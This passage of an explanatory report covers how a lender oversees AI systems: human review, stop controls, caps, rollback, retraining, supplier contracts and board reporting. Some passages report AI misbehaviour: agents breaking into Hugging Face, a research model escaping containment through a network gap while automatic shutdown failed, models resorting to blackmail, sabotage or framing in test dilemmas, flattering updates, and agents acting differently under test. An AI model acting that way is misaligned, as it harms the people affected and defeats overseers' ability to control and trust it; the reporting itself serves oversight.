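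The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, went further in a speech on 30 June, saying that relying on a person to approve all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, 2026). Seers (2026) describes the speech as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

The lender's figures support Breeden. If its agent makes 30,000 tool calls a month, approving them all would take 500 hours even at a minute each, and most of them would be harmless account lookups. A person approving one call at a time might also miss a problem that only several calls together create, such as two refunds that total more than the limit.

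Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about review, describing human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, provided that reviewers can recognise a problem and have the power to act. If reviewers have the responsibility without that power, the company has only an illusion of control. In October, the FSB said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

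The two positions are compatible for most of what a company does, because neither side proposes that people approve everything or nothing. They differ over whether to rely on review or accountability when the two compete for money and attention. An executive who answers for overall results has a reason to fix a model that treats thousands of people badly. That accountability does much less for a customer whose £120 in late fees came from a hospital stay, because one wrong refusal hardly changes the executive's figures. She needs someone who can read her discharge letter and change the decision.

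Regulators are therefore right not to treat review as the main control on a system's error rate, especially when reviewers see a tenth of its decisions. But the lender should keep review for cases where a person can get information the model doesn't have. If its reviewers can handle about 2,000 applications a month, they might take 1,400 borderline or unusual cases, 400 appeals, and 200 high-confidence refusals chosen at random. The appeals should go to underwriters who had no part in the original decision.

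## Stopping, limiting and changing a deployed model

A reviewer can correct one customer's decision, but that doesn't change the model. To deal with a fault that affects many people, a company has to stop, limit or change the system itself. The table lists the ways the example lender could do this, roughly from the fastest and bluntest to the slowest. The times are estimates.

| Means | What it changes | Speed | Who may order it | Side effects | How to check it worked |
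|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Ends all its decisions and payments | Seconds to minutes | Any duty manager | Work piles up and some cases are half finished | Payment records show nothing after the stop |
| Remove a power | The agent can still write but can't pay | Minutes | Any duty manager | Staff must make the payments | Attempted payments fail |
| Cap amounts or volumes | The most it can pay per customer or per hour | Minutes, if the payment system allows it | A duty manager to lower it, the accountable executive to raise it | Valid large claims wait | Try to exceed the cap on a test account |
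| Send more cases to people | Who decides | Hours | Head of complaints or chief credit officer | Reviewers may run short of time | Time per case and planted errors |
| Change a threshold | Which scores lead to a loan | Hours | Chief credit officer | Affects sound cases near the cut-off too | Approvals and defaults by group |
| Change instructions or filters | What the agent tends to do, or which replies go out | Hours to days | Head of complaints, after a test | Unrelated replies may change | Saved cases, then a live sample |
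| Roll back | Restores an earlier version | Minutes to a day, if the version still exists | Accountable executive | Old faults return | The same tests as for a new version |
| Retrain | Many behaviours at once | Weeks to months | Accountable executive, after independent review | Changes that nobody asked for | Case-by-case comparison with the old model |
| Replace | Everything | Months | Accountable executive, after telling the board | New faults, and staff must learn a new system | Run both systems side by side |

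A filter is software that blocks certain outputs, such as a reply containing another customer's account number. Like a cap, it works outside the model, so the model can't ignore it as it could an instruction. If the lender tells its complaints agent in plain English to stop paying refunds, the agent will probably comply, but the lender can be sure only if it cancels the agent's access to the payment system. Even then, someone should read the replies, because the agent may still tell customers that their money is on its way.

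### What a delay costs

The lender can estimate the cost of a fault in advance:

loss = hourly loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an update makes the agent wrongly refund £200 on 30% of complaints. About 14 complaints arrive each hour, day and night, so the lender loses 14 × 30% × £200 = £840 an hour. If a monthly check finds the fault after 720 hours, the lender has lost about £605,000. If a monitor detects it within an hour, managers take four hours to decide and engineers take half an hour to stop the agent, the lender loses £840 × 5.5, or about £4,600.

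Once detection is quick, most of the remaining loss comes from the four hours spent deciding. Letting a duty manager decide in 15 minutes would cut the loss to about £1,500. Making the switch work instantly would save only another £420.

The manager can use the same figures to work out how likely a fault must be to justify stopping the agent. At 15 minutes each, 14 complaints take staff 3.5 hours, which costs £84 at £24 an hour. A needless stop therefore costs about £84 an hour and a missed fault costs £840, so on money alone the manager should stop the agent whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%.

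The formula leaves out harm to customers. If the update made the agent wrongly *refuse* 30% of complaints, the lender would save money every hour and the formula would give no reason to hurry. The lender should therefore repeat the calculation, counting customers harmed instead of money lost. In this example, about four customers an hour would lose out, or about 3,000 by the monthly check.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

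The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened in detail. The fault was in ordinary software rather than a learned model, but the case shows what happens when a company can see a problem and has not decided beforehand what to do about it.

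Knight had installed new code on its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched the old program on. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signaled to the old program when an order was complete, and had not tested the program afterwards. When the market opened, the old program ran on the eighth server and kept sending orders because it did not receive that signal, and Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

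From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so staff had to remember it.

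Technicians then searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old program was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there also. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and the SEC found that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

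The technicians tried to fix the problem with a rollback, but made it worse by restoring one part of the system without the conditions it had worked under. The lender could make a similar mistake by returning to last month's agent while keeping this month's instructions and refund tools. It should save each approved combination of agent, instructions and tools, and test that it can restore the whole set. A rollback also helps only when a change to the system introduced the fault. If the credit model has become inaccurate because rents have risen, the previous version will probably be no better.

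American rules already required more controls on automated trading than Knight had. Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, brokers must have controls that block orders exceeding credit or capital limits set in advance, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight's review had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error nobody noticed, the certificate its chief executive signed said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

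The main idea of this rule also works well for refunds, though the lender's regulators don't apply it to them. A limit should automatically stop any action that exceeds it, because a limit that is only shown on a screen depends on somebody watching, remembering the number and feeling entitled to act.

### Authority to stop, and switches that fail

Walker and Fallon Smith argue that someone senior should own an AI system's performance from end to end and have the authority to press the kill switch. That settles who is accountable, but a senior manager may be asleep or on a plane when the fault appears. The lender should therefore also give whoever is on duty standing authority to stop the agent without asking anyone. A short document can set out which signs justify a stop, how to do it and whom to tell afterwards. It should include a promise that nobody will suffer for a reasonable stop that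 turns out to be unnecessary, because a junior manager on duty at night would otherwise have an obvious reason to wait until morning.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it watches.

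OpenAI also paused work more broadly that summer. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then considered each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

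A month later the stop control failed. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the network filtering of its restricted environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes, and decided to train a fresh model instead of continuing with the escaped one.

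In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. With the same alert and a prompt order, the September run would have ended in under 19 minutes. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to give the order. OpenAI was also stopping research, which leaves no customers waiting for an answer.

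The September failure is a strong argument for drills. Four times a year, someone outside the agent's team could simulate a fault on a test account without warning and record how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. The lender should then check the payment system's records for anything paid after the recorded stop, because a dashboard can show "stopped" while a second copy of the agent is still working. At least one drill a year should stop the live system, at a quiet hour, because a switch that has worked only on a test copy may not be connected to the live one.

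### Taking away one power

Stopping a model entirely is often more than the problem requires. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company's pause extended the restriction from one state to everywhere the same driving software might meet the same situation. A company can make a narrow stop like this only if its engineers have already built a way to switch off freeway driving separately.

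The lender could let its agent keep answering questions about opening hours and balances while staff take over refunds. If the records show that the fault is confined to one kind of complaint, such as late fees, the lender could stop the agent from issuing refunds for only those complaints. Early on, when nobody knows how far the fault extends, it is safer to stop the agent from issuing any refunds and then let it resume some of them later.

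Caps can limit a loss before anyone has noticed a fault. If the agent normally pays about £600 an hour, an hourly cap of £1,200 would block further refunds about 50 minutes into the fault that costs an extra £840 an hour. If the fault affected 10% of complaints instead of 30%, it would add only £280 an hour and the cap would probably never take effect. Valid claims would also reach the cap in some busy hours, so someone has to be available to review the blocked refunds and release the valid ones. The lender also needs a cap on the total paid to each customer, since an agent can split one large refund into two small ones. Caps on payments will not catch an agent that wrongly refuses refunds.

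### Moving a threshold, or overriding the model's answer

The chief credit officer can change a credit cut-off in an afternoon. Suppose a model predicted 500 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, but 650 defaulted, and the lender responds by lowering the maximum predicted risk it accepts from 20% to 17%. If 1,000 of those borrowers had predicted risks between 17% and 20%, and actual defaults were 30% above prediction at every score, about 240 of the 1,000 defaulted and 760 repaid. The new cut-off would have refused all of them. Lowering the cut-off reduces losses but doesn't make the model better at distinguishing borrowers who will default from those who will repay.

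Managers can also adjust a model's output directly. In 2018 the American property website Zillow began buying, renovating and reselling houses, using an algorithm and pricing analysts to set its offers. It closed the business in November 2021, and investors sued it, saying it had misled them about why purchases had grown.

 

The investors' lawsuit against Zillow is still open, and Zillow Group's (2026) filing with the US Supreme Court includes a judge's summary of their allegations. By early 2021 Zillow was buying fewer houses than its rivals. Under a programme called Project Ketchup, purchasing managers allegedly began adding "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's price, or as much as $28,000 on a house it valued at $400,000. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow told investors this was due to better pricing models and strong demand.

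In October 2021 Zillow stopped buying houses, citing a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it announced that it was closing its house-buying business, with a write-down of up to $569 million. It said then that it could not predict house prices accurately enough. The investors say the overlays were also an important factor. An appeals court let the case proceed as a class action in 2025 without deciding who was right, and a judge has set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

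Both explanations could be partly true. An algorithm can misjudge the market while managers pay more than it recommends, and someone who sees only the final price can't separate the two errors. If the lender lets managers adjust credit scores, it should therefore store the model's score and the adjustment separately, along with the approver's name, the reason and an expiry date. It can then compare defaults among people the model would have approved anyway with defaults among those approved only because of the adjustment. An adjustment meant to increase sales also needs approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on sales.

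### Why nobody can edit a learned behaviour like a rule

Suppose the lender finds that its credit model underestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people. Developers have to retrain the model on data that include the recent defaults. They can't add a line about self-employed people, as they could to a set of written rules, because the numbers in the model that determine those applicants' scores also affect everybody else's.

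Retraining could easily change 4% of decisions, or 800 a month. If 250 of those applicants are self-employed, the other 550 get a different result that nobody asked for. Some of these changes may be improvements, but the lender can't tell until it has reviewed all of them by group. It may also have to wait a year for the repayment results it needs to retrain the model. Meanwhile, it can put a written rule around the model, such as sending every self-employed applicant to an underwriter. A few rules like this are manageable, but staff will struggle to predict how dozens of them interact.

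Correcting a language model's behaviour in one situation may not correct it in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Anthropic using older Claude models. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text, to about 1%.

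Despite these apparently good figures, training on cases so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

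Another approach carried over much better. The team trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model matched the best result on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much training text, and it did best overall in the separate audit. Small details of the method mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%.

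Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic that December. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team wants better tools for predicting how training will affect a model, which suggests that developers can't yet do this reliably.

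The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found particular methods that carried over in their tests, which they acknowledge cover a limited set of failures. Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out. A provider's retraining may therefore fix a problem broadly or only where the provider looked, and a buyer can't tell which from a low error rate on the original problem.

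The lender can check the provider's fix for itself. Suppose its agent ignores hospital stays when customers ask for late fees back, and the provider says that retraining has solved the problem. Staff could test 100 complaints about late fees and 100 in which illness matters in some other way, such as a missed deadline for cancelling insurance. If errors fall from 30 to two in the first set but only from 30 to 26 in the second, retraining has corrected most of the late-fee errors but not the agent's wider failure to take illness into account. The lender should not share the second set with the provider, because passing a test means much less once the provider has trained on it.

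### Fallback, repair and restarting

People hesitate to stop a system when they have nothing to put in its place. The lender receives about 333 complaints a day. If it has kept six trained complaints staff who can each handle 24 a day, they will answer 144 and the backlog will grow by about 190 a day. After a week, more than 1,300 customers will be waiting. The lender can tolerate this for a few days if staff first answer people who are bereaved, ill or short of money. For a longer stop, it needs an agreement for help from other departments or an outside firm. Staff who haven't decided a complaint in a year will be slow at first, so the lender should have them handle some cases without the agent every month.

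When a lender stops its loan model, the fallback is a written rule, with underwriters handling unusual cases. The rule will refuse some good borrowers, but the lender can calculate how many by applying it to last year's applications. Otherwise, the chief credit officer would have to decide whether to replace a doubtful model without knowing how many good borrowers the rule would refuse.

Stopping a system doesn't undo its past decisions. The lender may be able to ask for a mistaken £200 refund back, though pursuing the customer for it is expensive and unpleasant. It can't withdraw a letter that someone has already read. A wrongly refused applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a loan offer three months later won't reverse that.

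Delaying an action can keep such mistakes reversible. If the lender held every refund for 24 hours, the roughly 23 wrongful payments in the 5.5-hour example would still be waiting when the agent stopped, and staff could cancel them. But every customer with a valid claim would also wait a day, including people who need the money for food. Holding only refunds above £100 would be a reasonable compromise and would cover all the £200 payments in the example.

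After stopping an agent, staff also need a list of the cases it left unfinished, such as a refund it had promised but not yet paid. Then they have to search the records for everyone the fault affected and correct the decisions, because fixing the model doesn't change the decisions it has already made.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. One duty manager can halt the agent, but the accountable executive should approve restarting it after reading a short written case explaining what went wrong, what has changed, which tests the new version passed and what would trigger another stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers of far more dangerous systems, including OpenAI itself, should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument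 about risk like those used in aviation, as something to work towards.

The lender can also restore the agent in stages. Jönsson and colleagues describe projects that move from a trial to a limited version to full release, with thresholds set in advance for each step. The lender could give the agent 5% of complaints, about 17 a day, and have staff read every reply. If the 30% fault were still there, staff would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing no errors on the first day. But they would have an 84% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of complaints, so the lender should wait until the agent has handled several hundred complaints without error before restoring it fully.

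### When someone else controls the model

The lender can't retrain the agent it bought, and it can roll back only to versions that the provider still runs. But it can always stop refunds, because they pass through its own payment system. It should put the stop control there, because a button on the provider's website may fail in the same outage that caused the problem.

The lender's control over model versions depends on its contract with the provider. The most useful term is a fixed version, where the provider keeps running the exact model the lender approved until the lender agrees to change it. In the meantime, the lender goes without improvements and may miss security fixes. A sensible contract therefore lets the provider make urgent safety changes immediately, as long as it tells the lender what changed the same day.

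For ordinary updates, the lender needs notice and early access to the new version so that it can test it on saved complaints. The notice has to cover both testing and approval, so if tests take two weeks and approval takes one, the lender needs at least three weeks. The lender should also have the right to return to the old version for a month or two after switching, because some faults appear only with real customers. One example is the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, which OpenAI could withdraw quickly because it controlled both versions.

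Providers eventually withdraw old models because running them costs money. The lender should ask for at least six months' notice of withdrawal, and for continued service while it moves to another supplier. It should own its instructions, test cases and complaint records, and keep them in a form that another system can read.

A provider's continuing influence over a model can worry a customer even when nothing has gone wrong. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September 2026, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

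The lender's practical protection is being able to switch to another vendor. Once a year it could run its 500 saved complaints through a rival agent and estimate how long a switch would take. If switching would take nine months and the contract guarantees only six months' notice, complaints staff would have to cover the other three, and the lender should find out now whether it has enough staff to do so.

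## Reporting to the board and testing the report

The example lender's directors will never see most of the 30,000 decisions its two systems make each month, so they depend on a summary. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that only 18% of directors gave a rating of good or excellent to the figures they receive linking AI's outcomes, risks and business performance.

A board can properly follow perhaps ten measures. Each one needs a limit, an owner and an action that everyone agreed on before the result came in. Without a limit, directors will argue about whether a result of 2% is bad, and the person responsible will defend it. The directors will probably just ask for another report if no action was agreed in advance.

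In Corporate Board Member's *AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue*, a former head of complaints at several large financial companies proposes a dashboard with five headings: exposure, performance, drift, incidents and accountability. These are sensible, but a board should also see how long staff took to stop each system in the last drill, and which questions about the systems nobody at the company can answer.

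### A one-page report

The lender's report for one quarter might look like this, with invented figures. A decision counts as wrong if independent reviewers with the full file would have decided differently. The brackets show the range in which the true rate probably lies, and a result counts as over its limit if the top of that range is above the limit.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Owner | Action if over the limit |
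|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 60,000 loan applications; 30,000 complaints, with £1.3 million refunded | £1.5 million refunded | Operations chief | Lower the hourly cap on refunds |
| Wrong loan decisions, all applicants | 2.0% (1.2% to 2.9%) | 3% | Chief credit officer | Send more cases to underwriters |
| Wrong loan decisions, people who recently changed jobs | 10% (7% to 15%): **over** | 5% | Chief credit officer | Underwriters decide all these cases |
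| Wrong complaint decisions, all customers | 2.0% (1.3% to 3.1%): **over** | 3% | Operations chief | Read another 900 cases within a month |
| Wrong complaint decisions, customers who write in poor English | 6% (3% to 11%): **over** | 5% | Operations chief | Staff decide these customers' complaints |
| Changes since approval | Credit model unchanged, but 15% of applicants now fall in a different score band; one agent update, tested before release | 20% of applicants; no untested updates | Chief credit officer; operations chief | Decide in writing whether to keep using the system |
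| Incidents | One: a mistake in the refund policy left 41 customers underpaid; staff repaid them all within 19 days | 30 days to repay | Operations chief | Explain the delay to the board in person |
| Time to stop the agent in the last drill | 26 minutes | 30 minutes | Operations chief | Repeat the drill within a month |
| Not known | Whether refused applicants would have repaid; whether the agent behaves better when it detects a test | None | Chief credit officer; operations chief | Trial loans to 300 people just below the cut-off; compare saved and live complaints |

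Applying the limit to the top of the range stops a team from passing by luck with a small sample. Reviewers found 18 wrong decisions in 900 complaints, so the true rate could be just above 3%. If they read another 900 and again find that 2% of the decisions were wrong, the top of the range falls to about 2.8% and the agent is within its limit.

The other two breaches cost more to deal with. Underwriters and complaints staff would take over about 1,600 cases a month, which at 15 minutes each is 400 hours. If a full-time reviewer has 120 hours a month for cases, the lender needs three or four more people, so the directors can expect a request for money along with the report of the breaches.

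Directors should worry more about an empty last row than a completed one, because no lender knows how everyone it refused would have repaid. Executives may feel that completing the row makes them look weak.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the credit model gets 400 of a month's 20,000 applications wrong, an error rate of 2%. If 1,000 of the applicants recently changed jobs and the model gets 100 of those wrong, the error rate for that group is 10%. The model gets 300 of the other 19,000 wrong, or about 1.6%. A board that received only the overall 2% would see a figure below 3% and look no further.

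Watching the average over time would hardly help. If recent job-changers had started at 1.6% like everyone else, their jump to 10% would have raised the overall rate only to 2.0%. The lender's sample is too small to distinguish a change of that size from chance.

Breaking results down by group can produce false alarms. If reviewers read 100 files from each of 20 groups, and the true error rate were 2% in all of them, the chance that at least one group would show 5% or more would be about 65%. The lender should therefore choose the groups in advance, based on where it expects harm, and confirm an alarming result with a second sample before redesigning anything. It can protect the customers in the meantime.

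### Figures that look good

A supplier might report that the agent was available 99.9% of the time, which means it was down for about two hours in a quarter. Directors still wouldn't know whether it treated customers properly during the other 2,200 hours. Knight Capital's router, for example, kept running throughout the firm's disastrous 45 minutes of trading.

Even good guides for directors include figures like this. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the American directors' association NACD, lists uptime next to accuracy as a measure of how well a trial is performing. The operations team needs uptime figures, but a board shouldn't accept them in place of error rates. PwC warns boards against relying only on counts of users, sessions or tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), yet its sample dashboard includes the share of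 employees who use approved AI tools daily.

Some risk measures are also easy to satisfy. PwC suggests reporting the percentage of AI uses that the company has ranked by risk. That figure could reach 100% even if every system were wrongly ranked as lowest risk. PwC also suggests reporting the number of serious incidents that staff escalated. If that number falls, there may be fewer incidents, or staff may be reporting fewer of them because they have found reporting unpleasant.

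A director can test any proposed measure by asking what it would have shown during a failure the company already knows about. While the lender's refund policy contained a mistake, the agent's uptime, reply times and number of closed complaints were probably all normal. Only someone checking the refunds against the correct policy would have noticed the mistake.

Sandlin and colleagues call it "circular governance" when people set the terms of their own oversight. To avoid this, the board's risk committee should choose the measures, and independent reviewers should approve any change in how staff calculate them. If management drops a measure, the report should keep showing it for another year.

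Bad news can also get milder as it is passed up to the board. An analyst might write that the model gets one in ten recent job-changers wrong and that nobody knows why. The analyst's manager changes this to "a higher error rate in one segment, under investigation". The chief credit officer, with many other things to report, writes "stable overall". None of them has lied, but the directors have no reason to ask about job-changers.

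In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey conducted with the business research group The Conference Board, 32% of 513 executives said management could help boards by being more transparent about key risks or internal challenges. This is a notable admission from the people who write the reports, though it doesn't measure how often executives soften bad news.

The lender's independent reviewers should write their own paragraph for the board. The chief credit officer may respond to that paragraph but not edit it. The reviewers should also send their findings to the people who manage the company's other risks. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and risk specialists, warns that a company is probably underestimating its exposure if only its technology departments handle reports on AI risk.

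### Who decides what

In *The AI reckoning*, Baig, Dave and colleagues (2025) advise boards to decide which AI questions go to the full board, which go to a committee and which need neither. They also recommend agreeing in advance which incidents must reach the board, and how fast. At the lender, the division could look like this.

| | The board sets | Executives decide | The risk committee's chair must hear within 24 hours |
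|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Uses the lender refuses, such as letting the agent judge who can afford a loan | Which permitted uses to try | A team has used a system for a refused purpose |
| Errors | The highest tolerable rates, overall and by group | Thresholds, instructions and staffing within those limits | One fault may have harmed more than 25 customers, or seriously harmed one |
| Stopping | Who may stop a system and who may restart it | When to stop and restart | A stop control failed, or someone prevented a stop |
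| Money | The most the agent may refund in a quarter | Caps per customer and per hour | A fault may have cost more than £50,000 |
| Suppliers | Terms the lender will not buy without, such as access to records | Which supplier to use | A provider's untested change reached customers |
| Evidence | Which measures it receives | How staff collect them | Someone altered records or suppressed a reviewer's finding |

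Staff should report these events as soon as they suspect them, without waiting for proof or for the next quarterly meeting. If the lender discovers the job-changer problem the day after a meeting and does nothing until the next one, the model will make about 300 more wrong decisions about that group.

The duty manager should stop the agent without asking the chair's permission, and tell the chair afterwards. Directors should avoid approving every threshold themselves, because they would then find it awkward to criticise the results.

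The figures of 25 customers and £50,000 are guesses that the board should revisit after a year. If the chair gets an urgent message every week, the triggers are probably too low. If none arrives all year, someone should check the incident log for cases that staff ought to have reported.

### Checking what management reports

A director can start by asking for a full reconstruction of one real decision. The director should pick the case, for instance by naming a date and time and taking the next complaint that arrived, and management must not swap it for a tidier one. Someone outside the agent's team then has a day to assemble the file, with the customer's name removed.

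One case quickly shows whether the lender can explain its decisions, though it reveals almost nothing about the error rate. If the file takes three weeks to arrive or lacks the refund policy the agent used, the lender would have the same trouble answering a regulator or a customer. One case per system each quarter is enough, and some should be refusals in the groups with the worst results.

Directors should also meet the independent reviewers without executives present at least twice a year. They can ask which finding the reviewers wanted to include in the report but couldn't, and when the reviewers last delayed a release. The risk committee should have to approve the head reviewer's pay and any dismissal, because people rarely speak freely about executives who can sack them.

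Walker and Fallon Smith suggest asking management when its measures last showed a problem and how the company found out. At the lender, "never" would be a worrying answer, because its systems make 720,000 decisions in two years and the most likely reason for finding no problems is that nobody looked hard enough. If customers or journalists found the last three problems, the monitoring isn't working.

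Internal auditors can check whether the figures are correct. They could recalculate the 10% error rate for job-changers from the 200 files behind it, and compare the 26 minutes in the drill with the payment system's records. These checks don't take much knowledge of AI, though auditors would need specialist help to judge whether the reviewers' method was sound. They shouldn't audit controls they helped design.

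For the systems with the most serious risks, PwC says it may be appropriate to have internal audit or an outside firm validate the model or provide assurance, a formal independent opinion. PwC sells such work, but the advice is reasonable for the lender's credit model, on which the whole business depends. Outside assurance has limits that a director should understand before relying on it:

- **Scope.** An auditor may confirm that staff carried out every monthly check without examining whether the checks could find the job-changer problem.
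- **Date.** An opinion on the agent in June may not apply after the provider updates it in July.
- **Access.** An auditor working for the lender can't inspect the agent's internals unless the provider agrees.
- **Payment.** The company under examination usually chooses and pays the examiner, so the risk committee should make the appointment and receive the full findings before executives can edit them.

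The board should ask the outside firm what it couldn't test and what result would have made it refuse a clean opinion. If the firm can't name such a result, its opinion is worth very little.

Complaints are useful because they come from outside the company. The former head of complaints writes in Corporate Board Member that the most damaging failures rarely begin as board-level crises, and that early signs include unusual patterns of complaints. This is one person's experience, not data, but it fits the lender's situation. If new employees make up 5% of applicants and 20% of complaints about refusals, someone should look at their files.

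A small number of complaints is much weaker evidence that all is well. Most people the model wrongly refuses can't tell that the refusal was wrong. If 5% of them complain, 100 wrong refusals a month produce five complaints, which are easy to miss among 10,000.

The lender's agent also answers complaints, so a customer who objects to one of the agent's decisions may get a reply from the agent itself. Staff should handle those cases, and the board should see how many there were and how often staff changed the result. The lender has no control over the decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, so directors should also ask how often it decides against the lender.

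### Directors who use AI themselves

A director could give an AI tool the last eight board reports and ask which measures have disappeared, which definitions have changed and where the wording about a problem has softened. Few part-time directors would do this by hand. The director can easily check any change the tool finds by comparing the two reports.

Jørgensen argues that such tools may lead regulators, investors and courts to judge directors by what they could reasonably have known, rather than by what they knew. Brian Stafford, who runs the governance software company Diligent, makes a similar point in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026). He asks what would happen if a board had not used AI to examine accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Both men work for companies that serve boards, and neither cites a court that has ruled this way.

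Board papers contain secrets, and a director who pastes them into a personal AI account may have disclosed them to an outside company. In the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) by OnBoard, a company that sells board software, 38% of respondents named data privacy, confidentiality and data use as an area where AI had harmed their board's effectiveness, making it the most common answer. An AI tool can also misread a table or invent a trend, and a director who repeats the mistake in a meeting wastes everyone's time and has less authority when asking the next question.

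Many public companies don't know whether their directors use AI for board meetings. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey from March and April of that year, answered mostly by company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff. Of the 73 respondents from public companies, 71% didn't know whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the previous six months. About half reported having no policy on the board's use of AI, and only 8% expected anyone to check the output.

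Surveys of directors report widely different levels of AI use. PwC found that 40% use AI in their oversight role. But Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, a survey conducted with Diligent's research institute, found that only about one in five had not used generative AI for any board-related work in six months. The second question is broader, since it would include asking a chatbot to explain a term before a meeting.

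Since many directors will use these tools anyway, the lender should give them an approved one that keeps papers confidential. Such a tool is good for finding questions and inconsistencies. Directors should check anything they plan to raise against the original papers, and put the question to someone accountable for the result.

### What surveys of directors show

A widely repeated finding is that 66% of directors know little or nothing about AI. Walker and Fallon Smith report it in similar terms and credit Deloitte, while Axios credits McKinsey. Baig and colleagues, who work at McKinsey, cite both Deloitte and a McKinsey board survey for the passage containing the figure.

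The number matches Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, which surveyed 695 people, 16% of them executives, in 56 countries in January and February 2025. Deloitte asked respondents about their boards' knowledge rather than their own, and 66% thought their board had "limited to no knowledge or experience", down from 79% in mid-2024. A board could fit that description even if two of its members knew a great deal.

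Another common figure comes from Gartner (2024), which found that 80% of non-executive directors considered their board's practices and structures inadequate for overseeing AI. Walker and Fallon Smith, like Gartner, call this a 2025 survey, but FinTech BizNews' *80% Of NEDs Feel Board Practices Are Inadequate To Oversee AI* (2024) reports that the 328 directors answered between June and August 2024. Baig and colleagues state that only about 15% of boards receive AI measures, but this figure comes from an NACD survey of private companies and may not hold for listed ones.

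Directors rate their knowledge of AI more highly when they are asked to compare themselves with their peers. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) surveyed 274 board members and 351 chief executives in March. Three-quarters of the board members thought they knew at least as much about AI as their peers, which could be true even if all of them knew very little. Nearly 40% of the chief executives said boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy.

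PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, suggests that recruitment won't quickly fix this. Directors named AI as their boards' biggest capability gap, but 81% said fit with the board's culture was very important when choosing a new member, and only 27% said the same of specialist expertise.

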